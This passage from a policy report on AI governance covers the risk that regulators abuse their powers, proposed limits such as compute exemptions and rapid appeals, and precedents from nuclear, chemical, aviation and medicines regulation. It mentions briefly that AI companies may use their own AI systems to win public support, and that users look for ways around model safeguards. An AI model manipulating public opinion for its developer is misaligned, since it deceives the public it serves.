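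*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what regulators could do if training compute stopped being the main source of new capabilities. They could look for a new bottleneck to control, but this might restrict access to useful systems and make the industry more concentrated than necessary. The paper's alternatives are more transparency and a regulator with the staff to handle a less predictable industry.

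Officials may also use their powers against companies they dislike. When Trump signed his order on 2 June 2026, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction, PBS reported. But he worried that the discretion it gave the National Security Agency's director could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. The order against Anthropic came ten days later, though under a different law.

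The Cato Institute (2026) has since argued that an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines, would probably punish politically disfavoured companies, and that the danger is especially high for products that can create speech. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the June order continues Trump's habit of governing by broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rule-making.

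Monitoring can be abused too. Sastry and colleagues warn that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip registry, and that hackers might take over remote off-switches. An official who left for a rival company could take valuable knowledge about training with them. Monitoring the use of hosted models threatens individuals more directly, because people ask chatbots about their health, politics and legal problems.

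Without controls, power wouldn't stay widely spread either. Barnett expects AI companies' political and economic influence to grow, and notes that they may use their own AI systems to win public support for continued development. The choice is often between a company and a government holding power, and a good system would limit both.

### Proposed limits on the overseers

Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so rules limited to large clusters would leave nearly all computing unaffected. The exemption would protect students and small companies, but it would also apply to someone running a dangerous open-weight model on 16 chips.

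They would also reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. Fines and lawsuits can deal with many smaller harms. Regulators should review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, because rules can become too strict or too loose. Regulators should also use methods that protect privacy, such as attestation, where possible.

The other safeguards are legal. A statute could limit what officials may demand and from whom. It could also require public consultation before new rules, protect whistleblowers, provide for independent inspectors within the regulator, and allow appeals to a court.

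The June order against Anthropic shows why the timing of an appeal matters. It took effect at once, and a customer's lawsuit against it was only a week old when the government lifted the restrictions. A right to a hearing within days would have been more useful than an ordinary court case, though officials might still need to act before the hearing in an emergency.

A company also needs to know which agency to appeal to. Trump's order of 2 June assigned the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to design the voluntary review, in consultation with several other offices. In a note published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, an expert calls this structure a "three-headed hydra" (CNAS, 2026).

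### Precedents from other technologies

Nuclear safeguards are the best-known precedent for input controls. Governments track uranium and monitor the plants that enrich it. Sastry and colleagues compare chip production to uranium mining and model training to uranium enrichment. They partly credit the system for the small number of nuclear-armed states and the absence of nuclear terrorism, although North Korea built a bomb despite it.

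Chips may be easier to track than nuclear material in one respect. A single company dominates some steps in making chips, while at least six companies make each type of equipment covered by nuclear export rules. But inspectors can detect uranium more easily at borders because it is radioactive. The comparison also fails once a developer has trained a model, since someone with a copy of its weights can skip the training, whereas a stolen bomb design is of little use without nuclear material.

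The Chemical Weapons Convention is a looser comparison. It lists chemicals that can be turned into weapons in known ways, while an AI chip can do almost any kind of computing. Making a chemical weapon also uses up the ingredients, but the chips that trained one model can train another as soon as the run ends.

For process controls, Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Nuclear inspectors can compare a reactor with its approved design and the well-understood physics behind it. An inspector at an AI company has no comparable standard for judging a model's test scores.

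Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and then oversee its maintenance. This suits a product that changes slowly, but an AI developer may alter an internal model every day. Aviation regulators also learn from crashes, which are hard to miss, while AI incidents can go unnoticed for months.

Medicines approval is the usual model for controlling outputs. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said that developers should release potentially risky models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Drug makers must provide evidence before they sell a drug, and the regulator can refuse approval. A similar requirement would be useful for AI, especially for models whose weights a developer wants to publish.

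But a drug trial tests a fixed substance for a particular use, and patients don't try to make the medicine more dangerous. An AI model can be used in thousands of ways, and its users can look for ways around its safeguards or, if they have the weights, retrain it. Drug trials also often take years, and a model would be obsolete by then.

*Beyond Training* draws on the monitoring of medicines after approval, in which doctors and patients report side effects that the trials missed. A company hosting a model could similarly report misuse from its own records. With an open-weight model, the reports would have to come mainly from users and victims, who may not know which model was involved.
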